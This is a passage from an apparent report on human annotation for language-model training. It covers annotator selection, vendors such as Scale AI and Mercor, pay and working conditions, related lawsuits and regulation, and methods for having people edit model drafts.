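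A vendor can have a low acceptance rate because many people applied, even if it chose badly among them. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 1,000 of them would make good annotators, and the vendor hires 150. If interview scores were unrelated to ability, about 15 of the 150 would be good, and the vendor could still advertise an acceptance rate of 1.5%. The complaints on Reddit don't prove that the interviews are arbitrary, because successful applicants have less reason to post.

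The best evidence on AI interviews comes from hiring for customer service rather than annotation. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel reported an experiment that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more applicants were still in the job after 30 days. Human recruiters assessed the interviews and made every hiring decision, so the experiment supports using AI to ask the questions but didn't test using it to score the answers.

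Scoring speech is of doubtful value for this work because annotators, unlike customer service staff, mostly read and write. An excellent mathematician who speaks English as a third language may pause often, and a system that marks down pauses would reject her for a weakness that never affects her labels. Such a system could also unintentionally reduce the range of countries and backgrounds in the team.

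A vendor could check how well its interviews predict the quality of annotators' work by comparing interview scores with later work. Because the people it hired all scored well, it would also need to give a paid trial to a random sample of applicants who scored badly. If they did as well as the people it hired, the interview would be rejecting good annotators for no benefit. Developers who buy from such a vendor can ask for this evidence, or give the vendor's recruits a written test themselves.

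The interviews also create sensitive data. Bianet reports that Mercor faced several class-action lawsuits in April 2026 after a security breach exposed recorded job interviews and facial biometrics. A written test on the real task would collect much less sensitive data.

### When experts are worth hiring

Experts have a clear advantage when a generalist can't simply look up the answer. On GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Highly skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on each question. Guessing would have given 25%. Judging a written answer may be easier than finding one, but a generalist who can't solve the problem will have trouble noticing a plausible mistake.

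Expertise can also matter when every answer reads well. In 2021 Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google asked professional translators to mark the errors in translations that crowd workers had already rated. The professionals clearly preferred human translations to machine ones and ranked the systems quite differently from the crowd. But they used a more detailed method and saw the whole document, so expertise may not explain all of the difference.

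Experienced people can still miss errors. In McAleese and colleagues' study, experienced code reviewers caught fewer of the inserted bugs than CriticGPT did. Generalists can also improve with practice, as the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study did. Keeping good generalists on a project may therefore provide some of the benefits a developer hopes to get from experts.

HelpSteer3 can't show how much the stricter criteria for science and coding improved the data, because Wang and colleagues didn't have specialists and generalists judge the same answers. A developer could run that comparison on a small scale by having a panel establish which of 200 answers in each subject contain serious errors, then giving all the answers to both groups. If specialists find far more of the errors than generalists in chemistry but not in travel advice, the developer should pay for specialists only in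 chemistry.

Different people may be better at judging different qualities of the same answer. A doctor can better judge whether advice about a medicine is safe, but a patient may be better at noticing that the explanation is incomprehensible. On questions of taste, such as which birthday poem is funnier, there may be no expert to hire.

### Whose preferences the model learns

OpenAI sent InstructGPT's annotators a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of them answered. With so few respondents, counts are easier to interpret than the published percentages.

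| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Gender | 9 men, 8 women, 1 nonbinary or other |
| Nationality | 4 Filipino, 4 Bangladeshi, 3 American, 1 each from seven other countries |
| Age | 14 under 35, 5 aged 35 to 64, none older |
| Highest education | 2 high school, 10 undergraduate degree, 7 master's degree, no doctorates |

Ouyang and colleagues describe the annotators as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia. Ten respondents gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, but the only nationality listed from that region is Filipino. The published ethnicity categories don't include South Asian, so the Bangladeshi and Indian respondents probably chose Southeast Asian as the closest option.

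More than half the team didn't respond. If there were exactly 40 annotators, the proportion under 35 could be as low as 35% or as high as 88%, depending on the ages of the 21 who didn't respond. OpenAssistant's survey had an even lower response rate. Of its respondents, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26, but only 270 people replied, about 2% of the volunteers, and the project recruited respondents through its own chat server.

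A survey of annotators can also misrepresent who produced the labels, because one annotator may produce a hundred times as many as another. Kilcher and colleagues warn that a small number of very active volunteers wrote much of OpenAssistant's data. A team could be half women while men produced 90% of the comparisons. To describe whose judgements are in a dataset, the developer has to weight each person's survey answers by the number of labels they contributed.

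The annotators were paid to follow OpenAI's instructions and judge answers to its customers' prompts, so even a complete survey wouldn't show that InstructGPT learned Filipino or Bangladeshi preferences. For example, a Bangladeshi annotator who correctly applied the rule about "football" was expressing OpenAI's preference, whether or not she shared it.

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model depended on particular annotators. They divided the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on data from four, leaving out each group in turn. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by the excluded group. The small difference suggests that the models had mainly learned preferences the groups shared. But all the groups came from one team with the same instructions, so the result doesn't show how well the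 models would predict the choices of very different people, such as retired people in Nigeria.

A model with good average accuracy may still treat some groups badly. If 5% of annotators belong to a minority and always disagree with the others on jokes about that minority, a reward model can predict 95% of the choices about those jokes while getting all of the minority's choices wrong. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving a minority's judgements more weight when a text disproportionately affects its members. A developer would need to know who gave each label and collect several judgements on each answer. OpenAI's survey of its annotators was anonymous, and most of the comparisons had only one annotator each.

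## Outsourcing the work: vendors, pay and conditions

InstructGPT's annotators could ask OpenAI's researchers questions in a shared chat room. Many annotators on later projects haven't known which company they were working for. The developer buys the work from a vendor, which often distributes it through a platform with a different name.

### From developer to annotator

Scale AI is the best-documented vendor. A developer such as Meta contracts with Scale AI, which distributes the work through its subsidiaries Outlier and Remotasks, where annotators sign up. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* cites a 2023 investigation by the news site The Verge, which found that annotators in Kenya didn't know Remotasks belonged to Scale AI. Neither company's website mentioned the other.

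Code names also hide the client. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with annotators, lists "Cabbage Patch" and "Jellyfish Rubrics" among Outlier's projects. Annotators there sign non-disclosure agreements, and one said Outlier strictly forbids them to discuss who the client might be.

| Party | What it usually knows | What it decides |
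|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, the purpose of the data, the price it pays the vendor | The task, the budget and sometimes the time per task |
| Vendor and its platform | The client, the annotators' records, its own margin | Annotators' pay, who gets work, whose account to close |
| Reviewer | The instructions and the submission | Whether the work passes |
| Annotator | The task on the screen, its rate and a code name | Whether to accept the task |

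The vendor decides how much of the developer's payment goes to annotators. When a client pays Mercor, a vendor that specialises in professionals, $100 for an hour of work, Mercor keeps $30 to $35, according to ZDNet Korea's *챗GPT 키운 숨은 손, '메르코르'…기업가치 14조원 돌파 눈앞*. Former Scale AI employees said pay there worked like surge pricing in taxi apps, depending on how many annotators were available and how soon the client needed the data.

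The client can set the time limits for tasks. A communications specialist told bianet, under the name Victoria, that the client on her project, a leading AI lab, had drastically cut the time allowed for each task. She could do little about it because her team leaders seldom answered questions and some had "No DMs!" on their profiles.

Each extra company in the chain makes it harder to say who is responsible. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* argues that some companies use this ambiguity to avoid accountability. When annotators for Google's Gemini complained about their conditions at GlobalLogic, a subcontractor, Google replied that GlobalLogic was responsible as the employer. Google also said that it audits subcontractors and requires them to follow a code of conduct.

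### The main vendors after Meta's investment

Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor were the most prominent vendors in late 2026. Surge runs the platform DataAnnotation, and smaller rivals include Micro1. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* reports that Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a $20 billion valuation. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* values Scale AI at about $29 billion as of June 2025 and cites a Forbes estimate of about $24 billion for Surge. These valuations reflect investors' expectations and don't measure how much labelling each company does.

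In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Other developers had reason to worry, because labelling instructions describe a model's weaknesses and the developer's plans for fixing them, and a competitor now owned almost half of the company that held theirs. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) cites a Reuters report that Google and Microsoft were distancing themselves from Scale, though neither had confirmed it. ZDNet Korea reports that clients moved to Mercor, whose revenue more than quadrupled.

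OpenAI had already been reducing its work with Scale AI for months before Meta invested, so the investment doesn't explain every departure. OpenAI and Google may not have broken with Scale AI completely, since Reuters still named them among the clients for Outlier's data in October 2026.

### Advertised rates

The best advertised rates are for professionals in rich countries. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay by Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who has interviewed data workers for six years. Rojas's AFP news agency report, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, gives some of Outlier's other rates. The table combines these with ZDNet Korea's figures for Mercor.

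| Work | Platform | Dollars an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in the United States | Outlier | Up to 180 |
| Doctors | Mercor | 170 |
| Checking data about political leanings | Mercor | 70 |
| Biology, Malay, or coding in Spanish | Outlier | 30 to 50 |
| Swahili, in Tanzania | Outlier | Up to 12.50 |
| Tagalog, in the Philippines | Outlier | Up to 7.50 |

An advertised rate can also fall. One designer earned $21 an hour labelling videos for Meta. The project ended, and days later the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

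Anthropic told AFP in late 2025 that it requires its subcontractors to pay annotators at least $16 an hour, and it doesn't appear to have announced a newer figure. This is more than twice the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 but less than California's, which is $16.90 in 2026. AFP doesn't say whether the rule covers time spent training or waiting. Scale AI told AFP that its rates are at least the minimum wage wherever it operates.

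### What annotators actually earn

To compare a rate with a minimum wage, a developer has to count all the hours the work takes:

effective hourly pay = money received / (paid hours + unpaid training + unpaid waiting + hours on unpaid tasks)

John, a British student, worked for Outlier at a rate of $15 an hour. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. If he received the full rate for all 36 hours, he earned $540 for 48 hours, or $11.25 an hour, which was below the UK minimum wage. Other Outlier annotators told AlgorithmWatch they estimated that, counting all their unpaid time, they earned about $4 an hour in Portugal, under $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany.

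Unpaid waiting can lower data workers' effective hourly pay. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a survey of 160 US data workers. Their median wage was $15 an hour, and they were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, about a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30% received pay for that time. Someone with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn an average of $11.76 an hour.

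Rejected and unfinished tasks reduce earnings further. A teacher with a doctorate spent two hours reworking a document for Outlier, but ran out of time before fixing an error the system had flagged, and faced getting no pay. Outlier suspended the account of an annotator in India for an unspecified breach of policy, and the annotator never received the $20 to $30 already earned. Outlier's terms allow it to withhold payment during an investigation and to close an account for any reason without notice.

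Even specialists with high hourly rates may get few hours of work. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each a day. ZDNet Korea gives Mercor's average rate as about $85 an hour. If both figures are right, the average contractor gets about 11 hours of paid work a week. Some surely want no more, because they have other jobs.

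Some annotators earn far less. Data workers in Venezuela made as little as 50 cents an hour during the pandemic, according to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026). Rojas reports that Remotasks pays around one cent for tasks that can take several hours. Much of the Venezuelan work was labelling images, so its pay rates aren't a guide to what people earn for writing or judging an assistant's answers.

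### Working conditions

Work can stop without warning. A consultant for the Russian company Yandex had spent two years on one project when he and about 30 colleagues got an email saying it was over. Victoria's project continued, but its workforce tripled, and annotators took new tasks within seconds. She had been billing 20 hours a week, but billed only three hours in total over her last two weeks.

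Remotasks closed its operations in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan in March 2024, and Scale AI has given different explanations. It told AFP that it had closed Kenyan annotators' accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed tasks, which the annotators dispute. According to Infobae, the company blamed the closures on "enhanced security protocols" and said it had given three weeks' notice, then admitted that the Kenyans never received the notice because of "operational errors".

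Annotators often have little recourse when this happens. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, reports that many data workers in Asia and Africa have no written terms of employment. Those who do sign an agreement may be unable to complain publicly. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia, told AFP that a company had not paid her about $900 for three months' work, but a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from naming the company.

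In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four European countries about monitoring at Outlier. According to The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, noyb alleges that up to 19 trackers monitor annotators and record their keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Annotators must also submit identity documents and videos of their faces, sometimes repeatedly and without explanation. Four annotators asked Outlier for copies of their data, and noyb says none got an answer.

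In The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, the company said that it uses standard tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' information and pay people accurately, and that annotators consent to them. Annotators on certain projects also choose to switch on a tool that records their screen activity. A developer has good reasons to check who is doing the work, particularly if it has paid for a doctor's work, but annotators' consent means less if they would lose the work by refusing.

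Some safety work requires annotators to read or write disturbing material. In January 2025 contractors sued Scale AI, alleging that such work had given some of them post-traumatic stress disorder and that they never received the counselling they had been promised. Scale AI disputed the suit in Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content*, saying that it doesn't take projects that may include child sexual abuse material. It told AFP that it always warns annotators about sensitive topics, lets them stop at any time and offers a support line. The plaintiffs say that they received no warning.

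### Satisfied annotators

In Ouyang and colleagues' survey of their annotators, all 19 respondents were glad they had done the task, and 17 agreed that the pay was fair. But this small team worked closely with the researchers, so the survey doesn't show what conditions are like at a large platform.

Annotators for those platforms most often praise the flexibility to work at home, at any hour, around a job or a child's school day. Scale AI told Gazetteer SF that the feedback it receives is "overwhelmingly positive", but the article, *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit*, cites no figures to support this.

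The critical evidence has limits too. A union campaigning for better conditions probably reached more unhappy workers than happy ones, journalists look for people with a story, and court filings contain one side's allegations. None of these sources can show what proportion of annotators have been underpaid, but they describe the same few practices, especially unpaid training and time limits that cut pay, in several countries and at more than one vendor.

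### How pay and time limits affect the data

Suppose a platform pays $5 for judging a pair of answers. An annotator who reads both and picks one in 20 minutes earns $15 an hour. If she also spends 15 minutes checking the facts, she earns $8.57 an hour. Checking reduces her hourly income by more than 40%, even if the instructions require it.

Bonuses can strengthen this incentive. Thomas le Bonniec, who spent two years studying Outlier, says it offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. An annotator who didn't sleep would have just over seven minutes per task. That may be enough for a simple label, but Jain and colleagues' raters needed about that long to check two or three sentences.

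A hard time limit excludes slow, careful work, though it may not make fast annotators careless. When the teacher's time ran out, she faced losing two hours' pay, and the client presumably lost a nearly finished document. Annotators in a hurry also have more reason to let a chatbot do the task.

The evidence that these conditions lower quality is mostly indirect. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they had inadequate training. These are workers' opinions rather than measurements of accuracy. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers and Wen and colleagues' evaluators missed many errors when working quickly, but neither study compared them with a group given more time.

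A developer could run the missing experiment cheaply by randomly giving some annotators 15 minutes per task and others 30, at the same hourly pay, and including gold items with known errors. If the annotators given 30 minutes find many more of those errors, the money saved by the shorter limit isn't worth the loss in quality.

Annotators paid by the hour don't lose money when they take time to check, which may be why Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage high-quality work that way, though hourly pay also rewards working slowly. Unstable projects may also do harm, because annotators can improve with practice, and a vendor that triples its workforce and drives away people like Victoria has to start again with beginners.

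### US lawsuits over employment status

Most of the legal disputes are about whether annotators are employees or independent contractors. In the United States, employees are generally entitled to a minimum wage and overtime, while contractors must rely on the terms they accepted. Vendors say annotators are contractors because they choose when to work, but the annotators who sue say the vendor controls the rate, the time and the method.

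Steve McKinney sued Scale AI in California in December 2024, alleging that it had promised him $25 an hour but paid only a fraction. Scale AI and the other defendants have agreed to pay $12.5 million while denying that they broke the law. Up to about $4.2 million will go to the lawyers. The court gave preliminary approval and held a final hearing on 30 October 2026, but the judge had not ruled by 17 November. Infobae reports that the settlement covers unpaid wages and expenses, while bianet reports that it also covers monitoring and psychological harm.

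Surge AI faces a similar claim. *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that the plaintiff, Dominique DonJuan Cavalier II, alleges that training was unpaid and that near-impossible time limits reduced annotators' pay. In Texas, the plaintiffs in *White v. Mercor* say that Mercor set their rates, controlled their hours, watched their screens and deducted time before paying them. Mercor asked the court to send the case to individual arbitration, in which each annotator would have to bring a separate claim in private. The court ruled on the request on 12 November 2026, but had not published its decision by 16 November. *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) describes another claim, on behalf of thousands of students and others.

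None of these cases is known to have produced a judgment on whether annotators are employees, and a settlement sets no precedent. Federal regulators have not resolved the question either. The US Department of Labor had been investigating Scale AI since at least August 2024 but stopped in May 2025.

### European and international rules

The EU adopted its Platform Work Directive in 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), although several others had already passed laws covering parts of the directive.

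Under the EU directive, a platform is presumed to employ a worker if the facts show that it controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Workers also gain the right to get information about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their conditions, according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* in The Brussels Times. If an algorithm suspended an annotator's account, the annotator could use all of these rights.

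Leila Chaibi, a member of the European Parliament who helped pass the directive, told AFP that it doesn't mention click workers. They may still be covered, because its definition of platform work includes work done online. Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) warns that the directive reaches well beyond delivery and taxi apps. Its coverage of intermediaries is weaker, because the presumption applies to the platform and much of the treatment of subcontractors is left to each country. Poland's draft law would extend the presumption to them. The directive covers work done in the EU, so it won't help annotators in Kenya.

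A new treaty could eventually do so. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, adopted Convention No. 193 on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. It covers online work, including data labelling, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Governments that ratify it must ensure that workers are classified according to how they actually work and are paid. Unlike the EU's rules, the convention contains no presumption of employment, according to Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work*.

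Accounts of the pay rules in the ILO's platform work convention differ. National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026) says that the minimum wage applies whatever a worker's status. Human Rights Watch says that it applies only to employees, and that governments should consider extending it to others. Mondaq's summary of the ILO's statement is closer to Human Rights Watch's reading. The convention binds only countries that ratify it. The US government voted against it and is unlikely to ratify it, but American vendors would have to follow any laws that implement it in the countries where their annotators live.

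### Leaks and breaches

Vendors hold their clients' plans and their annotators' personal data, and have exposed both. In June 2025 Business Insider found 85 Scale AI documents that anyone with the link could open. They included 700 prompts from an xAI project and at least seven confidential Google manuals about problems with Bard, its chatbot at the time. Other files listed thousands of annotators' email addresses, some with labels such as "cheating", and named people Scale AI had banned by mistake.

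Strangers could also edit some of the files. Anyone who changed the instructions could have changed the resulting labels, perhaps without the client noticing. Scale AI disabled public sharing and began an investigation. Surge AI had a similar problem with its safety guidelines and its list of websites.

Attackers breached Mercor in late March 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports at least seven class actions within a month. The suits allege that the breach exposed contractors' interviews, biometrics and computer screenshots. Some plaintiffs also claim that Mercor shared monitoring data with clients and used interviews to train AI models. Mercor called the claims speculative and later said the impact on customer and contractor data was "very limited".

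Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. The case is a reason for vendors to collect less data about annotators, since stored data can be stolen. A vendor may need to verify an annotator's identity once, but it can delete the video afterwards and avoid taking screenshots.

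### A checklist for buyers

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI developers and civil society groups, has published five guidelines for sourcing this kind of work. Its *Transparency Template*, a draft for public comment, turns them into questions for the team buying the data.

| Guideline | What the buyer should find out |
|---|---|
| Pay | Is it above a living wage once training, reading instructions and finding tasks count as work? Do annotators get paid, in cash, for everything they complete? |
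| Pilot | What will the pilot test, and how will the team change the project afterwards? |
| Choice of annotators | Which skills does the task need, and how will the vendor find people who have them? Should it try to keep them? |
| Instructions | Has the team tested them? Do they include examples of correct and incorrect work? |
| Communication | How can annotators ask questions, contest rejected work and give feedback? |

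The template also has questions for the whole company, including how many annotators the company employs directly, whether those on platforms can appeal against a suspension, what support they get after seeing traumatic content, and what data the company collects about them.

A vendor can answer most of these questions with reassurances, so the buyer should ask for records. Pay records should show what each annotator received and every hour they logged, including training and waiting, so the buyer can calculate effective hourly pay. Records of rejected work should show how many annotators appealed and how many won.

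The pilot is the best time to set the time limit. If the median annotator takes 25 minutes, a 25-minute limit will cut off about half the work. The buyer can then put the limit, the minimum pay and the right of appeal in the contract, and require the vendor to apply the same terms at any subsidiary or subcontractor that deals with the annotators.

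## Having people edit model drafts

An annotator can write an answer from scratch or start from a model's draft. Drafts become more attractive as models improve, as Meta found with Llama 2's safety answers. Even a good draft may contain a false date or bad advice that a careful reader can correct.

### From draft to finished edit

For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues published the edited answers and an account of what went wrong during collection. Their procedure had seven steps.

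1. Generate drafts. The researchers took two answers to each prompt from a wide range of models, using the larger ones more often.
2. Collect feedback. Three to five annotators commented on each answer, starting with a verdict between "not helpful" and "perfectly helpful". They could look at both answers again before submitting, which discouraged harsh comments about minor faults.
3. Filter the feedback. The researchers kept the three comments whose verdicts agreed most.
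4. Discard drafts that aren't worth editing. If most annotators found a draft perfectly helpful, there was nothing to improve. If most found it not helpful, it needed a complete rewrite.
5. Edit. A separate pool of annotators revised each remaining draft in line with the comments.
6. Summarise the change. Each editor described what they had changed.
7. Review the edit and prepare the data. Annotators redid edits that ignored the comments. A language model then checked which comments each summary covered, and the researchers removed the others from the training data.

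This produced 14,461 edited answers, about 18% of the 81,642 that had received feedback. The edits came with an average of 2.3 comments each. The researchers preferred several comments to one because people notice different faults even when they agree on an answer's overall quality.

Wang and colleagues needed varied drafts because they wanted to train models that could comment on and edit anyone's answers. A developer copying this procedure to correct its own assistant should change the first step and use that assistant's drafts, as it should for comparisons.

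Editors can also discard drafts themselves. In *Beemo*, Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) had 25 experienced editors revise answers from ten open models to test whether software could still recognise the results as machine-written. The editors worked without anyone else's comments and had two buttons for drafts they didn't want to edit, "Too bad" and "Already perfect". This is cheaper than collecting several opinions first, but one person decides whether a draft is good enough to leave alone.

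The automatic check in the last step can miss false claims, such as a date correction the editor never made, because the language model reads the editor's summary and not the edit. A reviewer can catch these by comparing the summary with a marked-up copy of the changes. In the *Beemo* project, two lead editors checked every submission by hand.

The instructions given to annotators who write feedback can affect how other annotators edit the drafts. Wang and colleagues asked for feedback on whether code had enough comments. Editors then lengthened coding answers by an average of 782 characters, while the average change in every other category was under 100. They attribute the extra length to added comments, explanations and code for handling unusual cases.

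### Edits that ignored the feedback

Early in the project, many editors made the changes they thought necessary instead of the ones in the feedback. Wang and colleagues call these "bad edits". After the tasks were redone, the researchers had both a bad edit and a good one for 3,274 drafts on general and scientific subjects. The main dataset has 6,044 edited answers on those subjects, so the problem may have affected about half of them.

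When the researchers inspected a sample of cases where the editors had disagreed with the feedback, the feedback was right much more often than the editors. They attribute this to the editors' incentives. An editor who accepts that an answer has a serious fault has to fix it, while someone giving feedback only has to point it out. Bad edits shortened the draft by an average of 122 characters and good ones lengthened it by an average of 33, which is consistent with this explanation because deleting a passage is easier than writing a missing one.

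Using separate pools of annotators for feedback and editing is a good idea, because someone who did both might avoid mentioning faults that would take a long time to fix. Paying editors by the hour would also help.

An edit can be bad without making the answer bad. One prompt was just "Tourism marriage", and the draft explained destination weddings in eight points. The feedback's only criticism was that some of the content was generic, such as a point about "unique experiences". The good edit deleted that point and changed nothing else. The bad edit deleted it too, but also removed a point about the local economy and added a passage explaining that many couples marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad.

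A couple planning a wedding might well prefer the second version, so it might be the better answer for an ordinary demonstration. But it is a bad example for a model learning to follow feedback, because the extra changes have no basis in the feedback. Editors therefore need to know whether to make only the requested changes or write the best answer they can.

### One draft and the data it yields

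Suppose a user asks how to get candle wax out of a cotton tablecloth, and the model writes this draft:

"What a great question! Let the wax harden, then scrape off as much as you can. Lay brown paper over the stain and press it with an iron on its hottest setting. The wax will melt into the paper. This also works well on leather sofas."

The editor makes three changes:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
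| 0 | None (the original draft) |
| 1 | Delete "What a great question!" |
| 2 | Replace "its hottest setting" with "a low setting" |
| 3 | Delete the sentence about leather sofas |

The final version reads: "Let the wax harden, then scrape off as much as you can. Lay brown paper over the stain and press it with an iron on a low setting. The wax will melt into the paper."

A developer can turn this one edit into several kinds of training data.

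| Data | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | The prompt and version 3 |
| Preference pair | Version 3 as the chosen answer, version 0 as the rejected one |
| Chain of pairs | Version 1 over 0, version 2 over 1, version 3 over 2 |
| Editing example | The prompt, draft and feedback as input, with version 3 as the answer to learn |

The demonstration also teaches the model whatever the editor left unchanged, so if brown paper were bad advice, the model would learn that too. The preference pair shows that version 3 is better but doesn't separate the three reasons. The chain separates them if the editing tool saves each change or a program can apply the changes one at a time.

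A chain works only if every step is an improvement, which isn't always the case. If an editor changes a formal answer into a friendly one, a version with half the sentences changed may be worse than the original. The developer should then use only the first and last versions.

### Training a model to edit

Wang and colleagues used their editing examples to train a model that revises answers according to feedback. After supervised fine-tuning, the model returned about 30% of drafts unchanged, even when the feedback named clear faults. None of the human editors had done this.

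The researchers suspect that the model had learned to copy the draft as a shortcut. Human editors keep most of a draft, especially near the beginning, so the next word of the edit is usually the next word of the draft. A model that always picks the most likely next word can keep copying to the end. The per-word loss reinforces copying, even though the purpose of the training is to teach the model the few changes that editors make.

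The researchers trained a reward model to score each good edit higher than both the bad edit of the same draft and an unchanged copy of that draft. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the editing model stopped returning unchanged drafts.

They then tested the system on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, an open model, wrote the answers, a second model gave feedback and a third edited the answers. A GPT-4 model compared each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model.

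| Answer given to the user | Arena Hard score |
|---|---|
| One unedited answer | 85.0 |
| One answer edited without feedback | 84.5 |
| One answer edited with feedback, before reinforcement learning | 86.4 |
| One answer edited with feedback, after reinforcement learning | 87.0 |
| Best of 16 unedited answers | 88.5 |
| Best of 8 edited answers, with more feedback on each | 91.0 |

The margin of error on the first four scores is about 1.5 points either way, so the rise from 85.0 to 87.0 could be partly luck. A weaker model, Llama 3.3 70B, gained much more, from 62.4 to 74.8. The last two rows are a fairer test of the method, because both used similar amounts of computing and the same reward model to pick the best answer. When a newer model picked, the edited answers scored 92.7, but there is no matching score for unedited answers.

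Feedback mattered most for hard prompts. On AlpacaEval, a test with simpler questions, editing without feedback raised the score from 57.6 to 67.4, a larger gain than editing with feedback. Developers may therefore be able to skip feedback for easy questions.

Edited answers also did better than unedited ones in a small human evaluation, as they had on Arena Hard, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Out of 44 valid comparisons, people preferred the edited answer in 16 and the unedited one in 7, and rated the two about the same in the rest.

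All these gains came from editing each answer before the user saw it, which takes extra computing every time. To test whether models could learn to give better answers without this step, the researchers generated edited answers to about 22,000 prompts and trained models on them as demonstrations. Nemotron, trained on improved versions of its own answers, rose from 85.0 to 88.4 without any editing. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 62.4 to 88.8, but some of that gain probably came from imitating Nemotron, the stronger model.

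People's edits thus helped the final assistant only indirectly, by training the model that edited its demonstrations. Wang and colleagues didn't train an assistant directly on the 14,461 human edits, so their results can't show how well such edits work as demonstrations.

### Choosing, ranking and marking

Annotators can correct a model's complete draft or work with the model turn by turn. *First-AID* (Menini, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for collecting dialogues in three modes. In the pre-compiled mode, a model writes the whole dialogue and the annotator corrects it. In the interactive mode, the model offers several versions of each turn, and the annotator picks one and edits it, or writes a new one. In the manual mode, the annotator writes everything.

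Bonaldi, Martone and Guerini (2026), in *CATCH-ME if you RAG*, used all three modes to collect dialogues in which someone answers hateful false claims with facts. The annotators were 23 fact-checkers and staff of non-governmental organisations. The researchers measured how much they changed with an edit rate:

edit rate = words inserted, deleted, replaced or moved / words in the edited text

In the candle-wax example, the editor deleted 11 words and replaced 2. The final answer has 35 words, so the edit rate is 13/35, or 0.37. The researchers treat a rate above 0.4 as heavy editing.

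| Mode | Model that wrote the drafts | Edit rate | Repetition in the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-compiled | GPT-4o mini | 0.31 | 4.3 |
| Interactive | Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned for the task | 0.42 | 7.9 |
| Manual | None | Not applicable | 2.5 |

Both assisted modes were faster than writing by hand, but the same sequences of words recurred more often across dialogues, partly because the drafts influenced the annotators' choice of words.

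The pre-compiled mode looks better than the interactive one, but the two used different models. GPT-4o mini would write hateful turns as part of a whole dialogue but often refused to write them one at a time. The researchers therefore had to use a smaller model for the interactive mode. They also think a model plans better when it writes the whole dialogue at once. A fair comparison would use the same model in both modes, and ordinary assistant conversations might give different results.

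These figures don't measure one advantage of the interactive mode. When an annotator picks a candidate and then edits it, the developer learns which candidate was best and how it could have been better. Meta collected similar data for Llama 3 in 2024. Annotators ranked the model's answers and sometimes edited the best one. Each edit gave three answers in a known order (edited, chosen, rejected), which make three preference pairs.

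Annotators who rank the drafts first also know which one to edit. But if both drafts are poor, the better one may not be worth editing, so annotators need a way to reject both.

An annotator can also work first and let the model build on the result. *AIANO* (2026) describes an annotation tool of the same name for information retrieval data. In its collaborative mode, the model writes a draft using the annotator's existing notes and labels, so the annotator's judgement guides the draft from the start.

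CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, went further and left all the rewriting to the model. Annotators read long answers about supplied documents, highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, and ticked boxes to give their reasons. The model that had written the answer then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from beginning to end, with each rewrite producing a new version of the answer.

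For the candle-wax draft, the annotator would highlight the greeting as unnecessary and the iron setting and leather sofa as inaccurate. Highlighting took only slightly longer than comparing two answers. On average, annotators marked 4.7 disliked passages per answer, so each answer gave several training pairs.

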